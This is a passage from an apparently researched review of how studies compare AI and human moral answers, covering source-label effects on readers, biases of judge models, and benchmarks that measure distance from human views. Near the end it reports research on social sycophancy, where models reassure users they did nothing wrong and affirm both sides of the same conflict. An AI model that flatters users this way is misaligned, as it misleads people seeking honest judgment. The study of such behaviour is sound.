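| AI wrote it | 80% agree (30 answers) | 65% agree (70 answers) |
| Human wrote it | 65% agree (70 answers) | 50% agree (30 answers) |

In an invented case, readers agree with 69.5% of the AI's answers and 60.5% of the humans', a gap of nine points. They also agree with 69.5% of the answers they attribute to humans and 60.5% of those they attribute to AI. Among answers attributed to the same source, they agree with the AI's 15 points more often than with the humans'. The gap in the simple comparison is only nine points because readers correctly guess that most of the AI's answers come from an AI, and that belief makes them less likely to agree.

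Removing the labels therefore does not make a comparison blind if readers know that AI wrote some of the texts. The better they are at spotting AI writing, the more the result resembles that of a labelled comparison. This may matter more now than in 2024, when the researchers collected their ratings, because many more people have since read a great deal of AI writing.

Readers formed these beliefs themselves rather than being assigned them, so it is hard to tell whether the beliefs caused the disagreement. A reader who dislikes an answer may decide for that reason that a machine wrote it. The answers themselves could also cause both the belief and the disagreement. In some sets of answers, readers took talk of "lives" and "saving" as a sign of AI, and they tended to disagree with answers that used such words, whether a human or an AI had written them.

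Typing errors and length changed readers' beliefs about who wrote an answer without being part of the moral argument, so they can help test whether those beliefs drive agreement. If they do, answers with typing errors should get more agreement, since readers are more likely to think a person wrote them. Garcia and colleagues found no such link, but the expected effect is tiny. If a typing error made readers 20 percentage points more likely to guess "human", and guessing "human" raised agreement by 8 points, the error would raise agreement by only 1.6 points. A study of this size could easily miss that, so the result doesn't rule out an effect of belief on agreement.

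The bias was also less uniform than it appears in the combined figures. On personal dilemmas, it was large for the set of answers that included davinci-002 (0.84), but could have been due to chance for the set that included davinci-003 (0.11). Garcia and colleagues think the bias is the finding most likely to hold for newer models, because they attribute it to people favouring their own group, which doesn't depend on what a model writes. The difference between the two models they tested is a reason to be careful with that prediction.

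### Identical advice, different adviser

In a 2025 paper that preceded their studies of OmegaAI, Myers and Everett isolated the effect of a source label by keeping the advice the same and changing only who was said to have given it. Participants read about an adviser, either a person or an AI system, who recommended a course of action in a moral dilemma. They trusted the AI adviser less. They also trusted both kinds of adviser less when the advice was utilitarian, meaning that it aimed at the best overall outcome even if that meant harming someone. Even participants who agreed with the AI's decision expected to disagree with its future decisions more than with a human's.

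The last result suggests that labeling a text as human or AI affects more than how people rate that text. When a person gives a sensible answer, people expect good judgment on the next problem too, but they are slower to expect this of a machine. This may be reasonable, because they know a lot about how humans behave in other situations and much less about how an unfamiliar program will.

Lower trust also doesn't always mean less influence. Aharoni and colleagues cite an experiment in which ChatGPT's advice affected people's moral judgments to a similar degree whether they thought it came from a language model or a human moral adviser. A survey of trust would have found a difference between the two labels, but people's later decisions did not reflect it.

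Labeling the source can also raise ratings of human writing without lowering ratings of AI writing. Garcia and colleagues describe research on persuasive writing, such as advertisements, in which people rated AI content higher than human content. Revealing the source narrowed the gap, but ratings of the AI content did not fall, so ratings of the human content must have risen. The research did not cover moral writing, and the same may not be true of advice. Still, it shows why a purely relative result can be ambiguous. If the AI's win rate drops from 60% to 50% when labels are added, readers may think less of the AI's answer or more of the person's, and only separate ratings would show which.

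### Errors in opposite directions

Researchers can reduce bias against machines by not telling participants whether a human or an AI wrote each text, and for some questions this is the right method. If they want to know which text gives better reasons, the author's identity is irrelevant, and any change in ratings when the texts are labelled is distortion.

Many of the questions in these experiments are about the author, though. Participants in the GPT-4 study judged which responder was more virtuous, more trustworthy and a better person, and nearly all of them thought they were judging people. A reader who sees a careful, even-handed paragraph from a student may infer that the student put effort into it and cares about treating others fairly. That inference doesn't hold for GPT-4, which can produce such a paragraph in seconds on any subject. In a blind format, readers therefore credit the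 machine with qualities that its writing would indicate in a person, whether or not it has anything like them.

A labelled format removes that mistake but introduces others. Readers may mark down an argument because a machine made it, or think the word "moral" doesn't apply to software. In the expenses case, suppose that the model's advice and the recruited person's both deserve a 5 out of 7. Unsuspecting readers add 0.4 to the model's score for its polish. Readers who see the labels add the same 0.4 and then subtract 0.7 because a machine wrote the advice.

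| Format | Model's advice | Person's advice | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 5.4 | 5.0 | Model ahead by 0.4 |
| Labelled | 4.7 | 5.0 | Person ahead by 0.3 |

The true difference is zero, but one format puts the model ahead and the other puts the human ahead. Their average is 0.05, which is close to zero only because of the numbers in this example. If readers had subtracted 0.2 for the label, both formats would have put the model ahead. Averaging two formats that disagree may therefore not give the true difference, and the side that leads in both may not be better.

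Comparing the two formats shows the size of the label effect, which is 0.7 here, but gives no information about the 0.4, because the polish is present in both. Aharoni and colleagues did not ask participants to rate the passages again after learning which ones GPT-4 had written, so we don't know how much of GPT-4's lead would have remained if the passages had been labeled.

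## Tests of language models as judges

Researchers often replace human raters with a judge model, which can grade the same two answers many times without fatigue. But developers train these models on human writing and preferences, so the models could easily have picked up some of the habits of human raters. Most tests of judge models used general tasks such as following instructions, coding or fiction, so applying their results to moral answers is an extrapolation. A smaller group of studies used judge models on moral reasoning, mostly with less thorough checks.

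### From a prompt to a score

In their pairwise prompt, Tripathi and colleagues gave the judge model a task and two responses marked A and B. They told it to ignore the order and length of the responses and to answer A or B, or C for a tie. In their pointwise prompt, they showed it a single response and asked for a score from 1 to 7. In both prompts, they asked only how well a response followed formatting instructions. In the expenses case, a researcher would ask about the moral quality of the advice instead.

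The researcher then counts the pairwise verdicts, often treating a tie as half a win for each side, and reports the AI's share as its win rate. With pointwise scores, the researcher compares each side's average. Leaderboards that rank many models often use Elo ratings, a system from chess. *UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the basic rule. Each verdict raises the winner's rating by K(1 − p), where p is the winner's expected chance of winning and K is a constant. If K is 32, a model gains 16 points for beating an equally rated opponent and about 3 for beating one it is expected to beat nine times in ten. Like the Bradley–Terry scale, these ratings only measure models relative to one another.

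When a language model gives an answer a pointwise score, it assigns a probability to every score it could give, and the researcher can use either the most probable score or the average weighted by probability. Suppose a judge model gives one answer an 8 with 60% probability and a 9 with 40%, and gives another an 8 with 60% and a 7 with 40%. The most probable score is 8 for both answers, but the averages are 8.4 and 7.6.

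Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared these methods on RewardBench, a set of response pairs in which one response is labeled as preferred. When OpenAI's GPT-4o scored the responses on a nine-point scale, its most probable score was the same for both responses in 17% of the pairs. The weighted averages agreed with the label in 72% of those ties, so the most probable score often missed a preference that was usually correct.

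### Winners without a clear difference

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, tested how well comparing two responses agrees with scoring each one alone. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, two small OpenAI models that are now several generations old. They judged two good responses to each of 29 tasks from ten categories, including coding, writing and maths. Each judge compared every pair 50 times, in random order, and scored every response alone 50 times on a ten-point scale.

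The average scores for the two responses differed by only 0.19 points with GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 with GPT-4.1-mini, and neither judge scored one set of responses significantly higher overall. In pairwise judging, they still picked winners but often reversed their choices when the comparison was repeated. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts on a pair differed from its most common verdict. This instability was concentrated in certain tasks. Each judge gave the same verdict all 50 times on roughly three tasks in ten, but on one reasoning task GPT-4.1-mini departed from its most common verdict 56% of the time. The rate could exceed 50% because the judge could also call a tie.

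Yagubyan concludes that forced choices can exaggerate differences that are tiny or don't exist. The results are better evidence that the differences are tiny than that they don't exist. The significance test compared the two sets of responses across all 29 tasks, and two sets can score about the same overall even if each has clearly better responses on some tasks. Repeated scores for the same response typically varied by about 0.6 points, so the difference between two averages of 50 scores has a standard error of only about 0.12. A gap of 0.36 on a particular task could therefore well be real. A researcher who scored each response just once could not reliably detect it, because a single score has a margin of error of about 1.2 points.

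The responses also averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, so neither could have scored much higher. As with the advice from GPT-4 and the newspaper ethicist, a win rate reported alone would suggest a bigger difference than the ratings do.

Tripathi and colleagues tested whether irrelevant features could decide which response a judge model preferred. In one experiment, both responses followed every formatting instruction, so the correct verdict was a tie, but the researchers had rewritten one to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering. Four judge models from the Llama and Qwen families gave the two responses equal scores in 85–93% of cases when scoring them separately. When comparing them directly, the models declared a tie in only 2–7% of cases, although the prompt allowed ties.

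A second experiment used open-ended conversations. The researchers recorded which response each judge model preferred and then rewrote the losing response in one of the three styles. The rewriting reversed about 35% of the pairwise preferences, but only 9% of the preferences implied by scoring each response separately.

Any rewording would presumably cause some of those reversals. A coarse scale also hides irrelevant differences partly because it hides small differences of every kind. But pointwise judging was not simply insensitive. In another test, one response followed all the instructions and the other broke some of them. Making the worse response more assertive made pairwise judging much less accurate, especially when that response broke only one or two instructions, but pointwise judging stayed about as accurate as before.

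Pairwise judging can still be the better method in some cases. Pointwise scores can vary between judges that interpret the scale differently, and whole-number scores hide slight preferences. In tests by Wang and colleagues, GPT-4o picked the preferred response 90.5% of the time in pairwise judging and 88.0% in pointwise judging. Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, did better with pointwise judging, at 79.3% compared with 74.2% at best in pairwise judging when it had to name a winner. Most of these pairs were not designed to mislead a judge, so a capable model could benefit from seeing both responses.

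Irrelevant features are also harder to identify in moral advice than in formatting. A reply's assertiveness doesn't affect whether it has three paragraphs. But if the friend has no proof, advice that calls the colleague a thief is worse for sounding confident, and a judge model that reacts to the tone may be judging correctly.

### Order, length and fluency

In a comparison between an AI answer and a human one, the order of the answers helps whichever side the researcher puts in the favoured place. In Yagubyan's tests, GPT-4o-mini chose the response shown first in most of its verdicts on 21 of the 29 tasks (72%). GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17 (59%), which could be chance. Yagubyan acknowledges that GPT-4o-mini had written one response in each pair, so a preference for its own style may explain part of the 72%.

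The students who compared photographs gave more weight to what they had seen last, but GPT-4o-mini, if its preference was due to order, favored the answer shown first. With such a judge, a researcher who always put the AI's answer first would give it an unfair advantage. Showing each pair in both orders would balance that advantage, but it would not correct for differences in length or fluency, which stay the same in either order.

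Length usually favours the AI. In the tests with open-ended conversations, wordier rewrites reversed 35% of pairwise preferences and 9% of pointwise ones, although the rewrites also used more sophisticated vocabulary. When a pointwise judge works through a checklist, a longer answer also has more chances to satisfy each item.

There is evidence that length affects how judge models score moral reasoning. *MoReBench* (2025) is a benchmark in which a judge model checks AI reasoning about moral dilemmas against criteria written by experts in moral philosophy. In each of three model families (Claude 4, GPT-oss and Qwen3), the smallest model scored highest, possibly because small models write out more of their reasoning. When the researchers corrected for length, the largest model in each family scored highest.

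The length correction multiplies the score by 1,000 and divides it by the average length in characters. This is hard to apply fairly to people, whose answers can be very short. An AI that satisfies 60% of the criteria in 2,000 characters gets 30, while a person who satisfies 10% in 100 characters gets 100. An uncorrected score could easily favour the AI for its longer answers, but this correction could just as unfairly favour the person for shorter ones.

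Fluency is likely to help the AI too, though perhaps not by much. In *Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), judge models were given knowledge questions and chose between answers in different languages. When the question was in English, most judges leaned towards the English answer whether or not it was correct. One possible reason is perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a piece of text is according to a model. For a multilingual judge choosing between English and Chinese answers, the correlation between lower perplexity and preference was only about 0.3 to 0.4, so perplexity accounted for roughly 9–16% of the variation. A person's advice with typing errors and odd phrasing would probably have higher perplexity than another model's smooth paragraph, and could lose some credit for it.

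### A preference for machine writing

Judge models can also favour their own answers. Zhang and colleagues compared the rating each judge gave its own answers in pairwise contests with the average rating the other judges gave them. On a set of difficult general questions, GPT-4o rated its own answers 38% lower than the others did, while the small model GLM-4-Flash rated its own 90% higher. Self-preference therefore varies between judges, so researchers cannot correct for it by subtracting the same amount from every judge's results.

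In comparisons with people, whether judge models favour AI writing in general matters more than whether they favour their own. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), a reanalysis of earlier experiments, found that judge models shared a preference for text by models, with no detectable extra preference for their own. If that is right, a researcher can't avoid bias against human writing by picking a judge from a different company than the model being tested.

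In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), judge models, unlike human raters, strongly favoured AI-written stories over human ones. Neither group knew who had written the stories, so the judges were reacting to the text. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) found no such preference when a judge model scored how relevant documents were to a search. The judge gave very similar scores to human-written originals and versions rewritten by a model.

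The difference may be due to the task. Rewriting a document leaves most of its content in place, and its relevance to a search depends mainly on content. A judge asked how good a story is has much more freedom to reward style. Asking vaguely which advice is more moral seems closer to asking how good a story is, while using a checklist seems closer to judging relevance. This explanation is a guess, and it may be wrong about particular models.

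A judge model's preference for AI answers isn't necessarily a bias, because those answers may be better. Human readers who didn't know the source also preferred AI moral writing in several experiments. A judge model that agreed with them would be repeating a human preference, including any part of it that came from style.

### The same text with a different label

Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, gave people and judge models the same test, so their study is the most useful for comparing the two. The test concerned literary style and had no moral content. The human texts came from *Exercises in Style*, in which the French writer Raymond Queneau retells one trivial incident in 99 styles. GPT-4 wrote versions in 30 of those styles. For each pair, 556 people and 13 judge models chose the passage that better matched the intended style. Some saw no source labels, others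 saw correct labels, and the rest saw the labels swapped.

| Source labels | People chose the AI's passage | Judge models chose the AI's passage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

In this test, swapping the labels changed people's choices by 13.7 percentage points and the judge models' by 34.3, so the judge models shared the human bias and had a stronger version of it. They were almost evenly split without labels, so their preference for human writing came from the labels alone. The effect on judge models was about as large with the plain labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", so the wording of the labels didn't explain it. If judge models treated moral advice in the same way, the AI would lose a large share of the comparisons it would otherwise win when the labels were correct.

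Labels that name a company can also matter. Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, had ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude models judge 30 short blog posts that the same models had written. Changing the labels moved a model's share of "best post" votes by up to 50 percentage points, but its quality ratings by no more than 12. The posts covered only ten titles, so the extreme figures are imprecise. Still, the pattern matches the earlier results, in which choices were easier to sway than separate scores.

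Newer judge models don't all favour human labels. In October 2026, Popov (*Same Text, Different Filename*, 2026) had three recent models score the writing in four of his own documents, changing only the filename, for example from "Document_from_Sergey" to "Document_from_ChatGPT". Compared with his own name or no name, an AI's name lowered the average score by 0.09 points out of 10 with GPT-6.1 Sol and by 0.20 with Gemini 4 Argon, but raised it by 0.12 with Claude Sonnet 5.5.

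Some documents showed larger effects than these averages suggest. For one document, Claude Sonnet 5.5's average score varied by 0.85 points depending on the name attached to it. A researcher who used many documents might find almost no average bias, even though the name had determined the result for some of them.

Labels may influence newer models less, but the difference in results could also come from the question format. Popov asked for separate scores, while Haverals and Martin asked for choices, and a shift of 0.2 points could be enough to reverse a close choice. Separating the two explanations would require giving old and new judge models the same texts in both formats.

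### Judge models on moral reasoning

Two of Yagubyan's 29 tasks were about ethics. GPT-4o-mini never changed its verdict on them, whereas GPT-4.1-mini went against its most common verdict 27% of the time. Two tasks are too few to show whether moral comparisons are unusually unstable.

In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) used a judge model to grade the moral reasoning in more than 600 responses that 13 models gave to six dilemmas, including whether a man may steal a drug to save his wife. The judge assigned each response to one of the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment, through obeying society's rules at stage 4, to universal principles at stage 6. It placed 86% of the responses in the top two stages, compared with about 20% for humans.

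Kasat and colleagues argue that training has taught models the language of mature moral reasoning without the development behind it, not that the models are morally more advanced than people. They point out that some models gave high-stage reasons for choices typical of a lower stage. But the judge model may also have learned only the language. If it assigns any response that mentions rights and dignity to stage 5 or 6, it will find advanced reasoning everywhere and little difference between dilemmas.

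To check the judge, Kasat and colleagues repeated the grading with GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3. The average stages were 5.42, 5.47 and 5.35. The result therefore did not come from one unusual judge model, but all three models had similar training and could share the same mistake. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) found a similar problem in legal reasoning. Its judge models ranked three ways of prompting a model in the same order as human annotators did, but their scores agreed with one another more than with the humans' scores. Kasat and colleagues accept that future work should compare the judge's grades with human ones.

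A separate problem is that the judge model didn't grade any human answers, so the study compares its grades with approximate figures for people in general. For their human reference, the researchers rely on research on moral development and on the Moral Machine experiment, which recorded whom people thought a self-driving car should spare but not why. If the same judge also placed most people's answers in the top two stages, much of the gap would disappear.

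Asking a judge model to compare an answer with a typical person's would create a similar problem. The result would depend on the model's estimate of how moral people are, which can't be inferred from its accuracy at comparing two written answers. A model trained on news reports and arguments could underestimate how moral people are, while one trained to be polite could overestimate it.

MoReBench tested AI judges against two human experts, who decided whether responses from three AI models met each criterion and agreed well with each other. The best judge, GPT-5, scored 77% on F1, a measure of accuracy that counts both missed and wrongly credited criteria. This figure comes from GPT-5's weakest category, so its overall accuracy was probably higher. MoReBench chose GPT-oss-120b instead, which scored 76% at about an eightieth of the cost.

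The judge also graded human writing. Experts wrote good arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 of the dilemmas, and the judge gave the two sets average scores of 0.53 and 0.55, a difference that could be due to chance. The judge and its checklist therefore didn't seem to favour one side of a dilemma.

A judge can apply a checklist accurately and still produce a misleading score if the checklist is poor. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) paired criteria written by MoReBench's experts with AI-written criteria that made the same or nearly the same moral point. The same AI answers met the experts' versions 81.4% of the time and the AI-written versions 89.4%. The experts had often added demands, such as requiring an answer to mention a consideration and explain how it affected the conclusion.

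Zhu and Lazar then used two AI models to make 44% of the experts' criteria more general, as the benchmark's instructions require. The average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3, although their answers hadn't changed. A looser criterion is also easier for a poor answer to meet, so the rise doesn't prove that the original scores were too low. Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89.0 after the change, nearly the same as the average. But the rise does show that a model's score under one version of the criteria should not be compared with a person's score under the other.

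Some researchers check one judge model against another. In *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?* (2026), researchers trained a cheaper judge for MoReBench that agreed with GPT-5 87% of the time on the main dilemmas and 69% on questions that ask for reasoning within a particular moral theory. Errors can accumulate when one model is checked against another. If GPT-5 agreed with experts on 80% of yes-or-no decisions, a judge that agreed with GPT-5 on 87% of them would agree with the experts only about 72% of the time, assuming its disagreements with GPT-5 were unrelated to GPT-5's mistakes.

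Disagreement among people limits how well any judge model can be checked against human answers. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), three people chose the preferable action in 100 everyday dilemmas, and any two of them agreed only about two thirds of the time. Their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was between 0.32 and 0.36. They agreed much more (0.92) on whether an action would benefit the person described. A judge model that disagrees with a person about what is right may therefore be no worse than a second person.

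A better benchmark for a judge's agreement with people is how often people agree with one another. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which tests AI systems for undesirable behaviour, made this comparison with six annotators and 90 examples. Its judge model agreed with the annotators 86.7% of the time, while the annotators agreed with one another 88.9% of the time. In a smaller check in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026), two co-authors rated 40 cases without seeing the models' moral ratings, and their ratings broadly agreed with the models'.

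A judge that does well on such a check may still be less accurate when it compares AI with people. The experts in MoReBench's accuracy check and the annotators in *EUDAIMONIA* graded responses written by AI, so their agreement with the judge doesn't show how accurately it grades responses written by people. Suppose an AI and a person both meet 80% of the criteria, and the judge never credits a criterion that an answer fails to meet. If it overlooks 5% of the criteria met in the AI's tidy paragraphs and 15% of those met in the person's hurried ones, it will score them 76% and 68%. In a check on AI answers alone, the judge would be right about 96% of the criteria, but the researcher would report that the AI was eight points ahead when the two had done equally well.

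## Benchmarks that set model answers beside human answers

Many benchmarks measure how closely an AI's moral answers match people's, without judging which answers are better. The researcher collects people's answers to a set of moral questions, reduces them to one figure per question, puts the same questions to a model, and calculates how far apart the two sets of figures are. Researchers compare every model with the same human answers, so a poor choice at any step affects all the scores.

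### What the distance measures

*Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* uses the Moral Machine's dilemmas about which of two groups a self-driving car should spare. It summarises the choices of people and of each model as nine preferences, such as how much more likely they are to spare the young than the old. The distance between a model and people is

D = √[(m₁ − h₁)² + … + (m₉ − h₉)²]

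Here m is the model's preference in each category and h is people's. A January 2024 version of GPT-4 was closest to people, at a distance of 0.6, while Claude 3 Opus was at 1.2.

Squaring the differences removes their direction. People in the original experiment preferred to spare physically fit characters over less fit ones. If that preference were 20 percentage points, a model that ignored fitness would differ from people by 20 points, and so would a model that favoured the fit by 40 points. Both models would get the same score in that category, though most people would presumably think the second one worse.

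Knowing how a model's answers differ from people's doesn't settle whose answers are better. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (Marraffini, Cotton et al., 2025) gave 15 models a questionnaire that measures agreement with utilitarian ideas on a scale from 1 to 7. On helping strangers at a cost to oneself, GPT-4 averaged 3.64 and a sample of the public 3.65. On harming some people for a greater good, GPT-4 averaged 2.04 and the public 3.31. A philosopher who thinks it wrong to sacrifice innocent people would prefer GPT-4's answers on harm, and a utilitarian would prefer the public's. The benchmark doesn't treat any position as correct, so it measures only how the models differ from people.

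Other researchers report a correlation, which can make a model look closer to people than a measure of the distance between their ratings does. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a study that compared two OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and GPT-4o, with 940 people who rated 60 situations. The models' ratings correlated highly with the human averages but differed clearly from them in 52 of the 60 situations. Both results can be true because a correlation measures only whether two sets of ratings rise and fall together. For example, if people rate three acts −1, 0 and +1 and a model rates them −3, 0 and +3, the correlation is a perfect 1.

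### Whose answers count

Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, asked 21 models to rate 116 short descriptions of bad behaviour from 0 ("not at all wrong") to 4 ("extremely wrong"). He then subtracted the average human ratings from the models' ratings, using data other researchers had published in 2015 from a nationally representative sample of American adults. Most of the behaviours violated one of six "moral foundations" in the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's theory. The models tended to rate violations of care, fairness and liberty more severely than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity less severely. Almost every company's larger and more capable models were further from the human average than its other models.

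A representative sample is better than a convenience sample, but its average may not represent anyone in particular. In earlier research, American liberals cared most about care and fairness, while conservatives valued all the foundations more equally. Suppose half the country rates a girl's disobedience to her father 1 and the other half rates it 3. A model that answers 2 would match the average without agreeing with anyone, and a model that answers 1 would be a full point off despite agreeing with half the country. The models in this experiment differed from the average in the same direction as liberals do, so some of them may have been close to many actual Americans. Kirgis calls the drift from the average "(possibly) concerning", but also asks whether matching people should be the goal at all.

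Marraffini and colleagues found the opposite: larger models tended to give answers closer to the public's. The two benchmarks covered different moral questions and partly different models, so the results don't contradict each other, but they show that more capable models don't always answer less like people.

The choice of lay sample mattered less than one might expect in the utilitarianism benchmark. The benchmark used 282 people, about 80% of whom had attended college. Other researchers gave the questionnaire to 15,420 people in ten Latin American countries and found similar averages, 3.88 for helping strangers and 3.38 for harm. Philosophers' answers varied with the moral theory they held, so a researcher who replaced the public with philosophers would also have to decide which theory's supporters to recruit.

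### When 60 people out of 100 become "people"

Disagreement is harder to handle when the answer is a verdict rather than a rating. Suppose 60 of 100 people say the friend in the expenses case should not report the colleague, and the other 40 say he should. Many benchmarks would record "don't report" as the human answer. The table shows how three models would score under that rule and two others.

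| Model's answers over many repetitions | Matches the majority verdict | Gap from the human proportion | Chance of agreeing with a randomly chosen person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "don't report" | 100% | 0.40 | 60% |
| "Don't report" 60% of the time | 60% | 0 | 52% |
| Always "report" | 0% | 0.60 | 40% |

Under the majority rule, the third model gets no credit even though 40 people agree with it. The rule works the same way when 99 out of 100 people agree, so a model loses no more credit for answering that cruelty is acceptable than for siding with a large minority. If the researcher compares proportions instead, the second model gets a perfect score. That model would be useful for predicting survey results but would be a strange adviser, because the advice each friend received would depend on chance.

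Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, chose to compare proportions. Their Moral Dilemma Dataset contains 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, with an average of 32 human judgments each. They asked each model for as many judgments as people had given and calculated

Δ = |P(human) − P(model)|

where P is the proportion who found the behaviour acceptable. The best individual models, all from OpenAI, averaged 0.25. They matched people well when people nearly all agreed, but their average gap rose to about 0.34 when people were almost evenly split.

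Russo and colleagues correctly conclude that models fail to reproduce human disagreement, but part of the pattern follows from the formula for the gap. A model that always gave the majority verdict would have a gap of 0.05 when 95% of people agreed and 0.50 when they were evenly split, so its score would get worse as disagreement increased. When opinion is evenly divided, two random groups of 32 people will differ by about 0.10 on average, which makes 0.10 a fairer target than zero for close cases.

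They also compared the values behind the verdicts. The models' ten most common values, such as autonomy and care, accounted for 81.6% of all the values they mentioned, compared with 35.2% for people's ten most common. But each set of human reasons came from a crowd, while a model's came from one system answering repeatedly. One person who answered 32 times would probably also return to a few values, so the comparison doesn't show that a model considers fewer values than an individual human adviser would. The narrow range still matters if a model is supposed to represent public opinion, and it may matter if millions of people consult the same model.

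### Indecision and approval

A split in human answers can also hide people who have no firm view. *Who gets the kidney?* (Fetzer, 2026) describes research led by Hadi Hosseini of Penn State University on which of two hypothetical patients should receive a donated kidney. The researchers gave models the same choices that hundreds of people had faced in earlier studies, and some versions included a coin-flip option. People often expressed indecision, but the models almost never chose the coin flip. The models also tended to focus on a single factor, such as a patient's drinking, while people balanced several.

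Suppose that 30 of the 100 people in the expenses case can't decide. If the question forces them to choose and they divide evenly, the 60/40 split consists of 45 people who oppose reporting, 25 who favour it and 30 who don't know. Fewer than half of the people then hold the "majority verdict". A model that always outputs "don't report" would match the recorded human answer, but its answers would show far more certainty than the people have.

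Being less decisive isn't necessarily better, though. Hosseini suggests that people may choose the coin to avoid responsibility for the outcome. A coin flip seems fair between two patients with equal claims, but it could also let people avoid a difficult comparison. The difference between people and models is worth knowing about, but researchers would need a separate argument to count it against the models.

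A benchmark can also compare how often models and people behave in a certain way. ELEPHANT, by Myra Cheng and colleagues, measures social sycophancy, the tendency to protect users' good opinion of themselves, for instance by assuring them that they did nothing wrong. The score is the model's rate of such answers minus the rate among people responding to the same requests. If a model approves of what 70% of users did, it scores 40 points if people approved of 30% and 10 points if they approved of 60%. Strangers on a forum are presumably blunter than friends, so the choice of people could greatly change the score. A score of zero would mean only that the model flatters users as often as those people did.

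It is possible to test for flattery without a human rate. As van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, report, Cheng and colleagues presented models with opposing accounts of the same conflict, and the models affirmed both in nearly half of the cases. If one party really was in the wrong, one of those answers was mistaken, whatever people would have said. (If neither was, affirming both may be correct.)

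### A rating from people and an essay from the model

Even with well-chosen people, the comparison can fail if the people and the models answer different forms of the question. Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, wrote scenarios in which a government restricts a right, such as detaining suspects without charge after a series of threats. Eleven models rated how far they endorsed the restriction, from 1 ("strongly reject") to 5 ("strongly endorse"). The models also answered in a paragraph, which a judge model scored on the same scale. Four computer science graduate students rated 20 of the scenarios.

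None of the 11 models differed significantly from the students on the rating scale, but nine did in their open-ended answers. It would be easy to conclude that models seem human when they pick a number and reveal other values when they write freely. The size of the gaps supports this for some models and not for others:

| Model | Gap from people, rating scale | Gap from people, open-ended |
|---|---|---|
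| Mistral Medium 3 | +0.39 | +0.28 (significant) |
| GPT-4o | +0.34 | +0.18 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +0.34 | +0.30 (significant) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.24 | +0.85 (significant) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.14 | −0.60 (significant) |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.04 | +0.47 (significant) |

Mistral Medium 3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo were closer to people in their open-ended answers than on the scale, yet only their open-ended gaps were statistically significant. Significance depends on the size of the gap and on the amount and spread of the data. The researchers collected five open-ended answers per scenario, which probably made that test more sensitive. The format did make a real difference for Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Sonnet 4, which moved in opposite directions. Across all 11 models, the average gap was 0.22 on the scale and 0.29 in open-ended answers. If we ignore the direction of the gaps, the averages are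 0.22 and 0.44. The gaps therefore roughly doubled, which is a less dramatic change than the rise from zero to nine in the number of models with significant gaps.

The students never wrote open-ended answers, so the second comparison is between numbers the students chose and numbers a judge model assigned to essays. A person who marks "conditionally endorse" might also sound more or less permissive when writing a paragraph. Without written answers from the students, we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the models' values and how much from the change of task.

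The students also disagreed with one another far more than the models differed from the student average. The most permissive student averaged 3.60 and the strictest 2.10. On the rating scale, all 11 models would have looked too permissive compared with the strictest student alone, and too strict compared with the most permissive. Samway and colleagues call this part of their work exploratory, so any conclusion about people should be tentative.

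The test language also differed, as the students read English but the models answered in eight languages. GPT-3.5 Turbo's average endorsement was 2.82 in Spanish and 4.6 in Hindi. The model's distance from "people" would therefore depend heavily on the test language, unless people's answers varied by language in the same way.

### A verdict or some advice

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested how format affects models' verdicts, using 1,200 versions of dilemmas from the same Reddit forum that Russo and colleagues used. When four models had to give a verdict and then explain it, they judged the narrator solely at fault in 38.2% of cases. When the models saw the story with no instructions, they mostly offered support and practical advice instead of assigning blame. Another model inferred verdicts from these replies, and 9.2% of those verdicts put the narrator solely at fault.

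If people on the forum blamed the storyteller in 30% of cases, one format would make these models look harsher than people and the other would make them look far too lenient. Some of the 29-point drop may come from errors in classifying the replies, since two people who checked 100 of them agreed on the exact verdict only 66% of the time. But the drop is too large to be mostly misclassification. One reason for it is that the models gave no verdict in about a fifth of their unprompted replies to the unaltered stories.

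People and models may also read different versions of a story. Russo and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the Reddit posts before the models judged them, so that the models couldn't rely on memory of the originals or recognise the forum's style. The human judgments were of the original posts. The researchers checked that readers understood the main facts the same way in both versions, but this doesn't establish that they would have reached the same verdict.

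When Van Nuenen and Sachdeva retold posts as ordinary first-person dilemmas without the forum's language, 21.3% of the models' verdicts changed. Retelling them in the third person changed 27.3%. About 8% of verdicts changed even when the text stayed the same, so most of the changes after retelling were due to the retelling itself. Some of the gap between people and models in the Moral Dilemma Dataset could therefore come from differences between the texts they judged. The researchers could still test this by asking people to judge the rewritten posts.

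### "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?"

Anyone who says yes to "Do you approve of reporting the colleague?" should say no to "Do you oppose reporting the colleague?" Cheung, Maier and Lieder found in 2025 that language models often gave the same answer to both versions of such questions, and did so far more often than people did.

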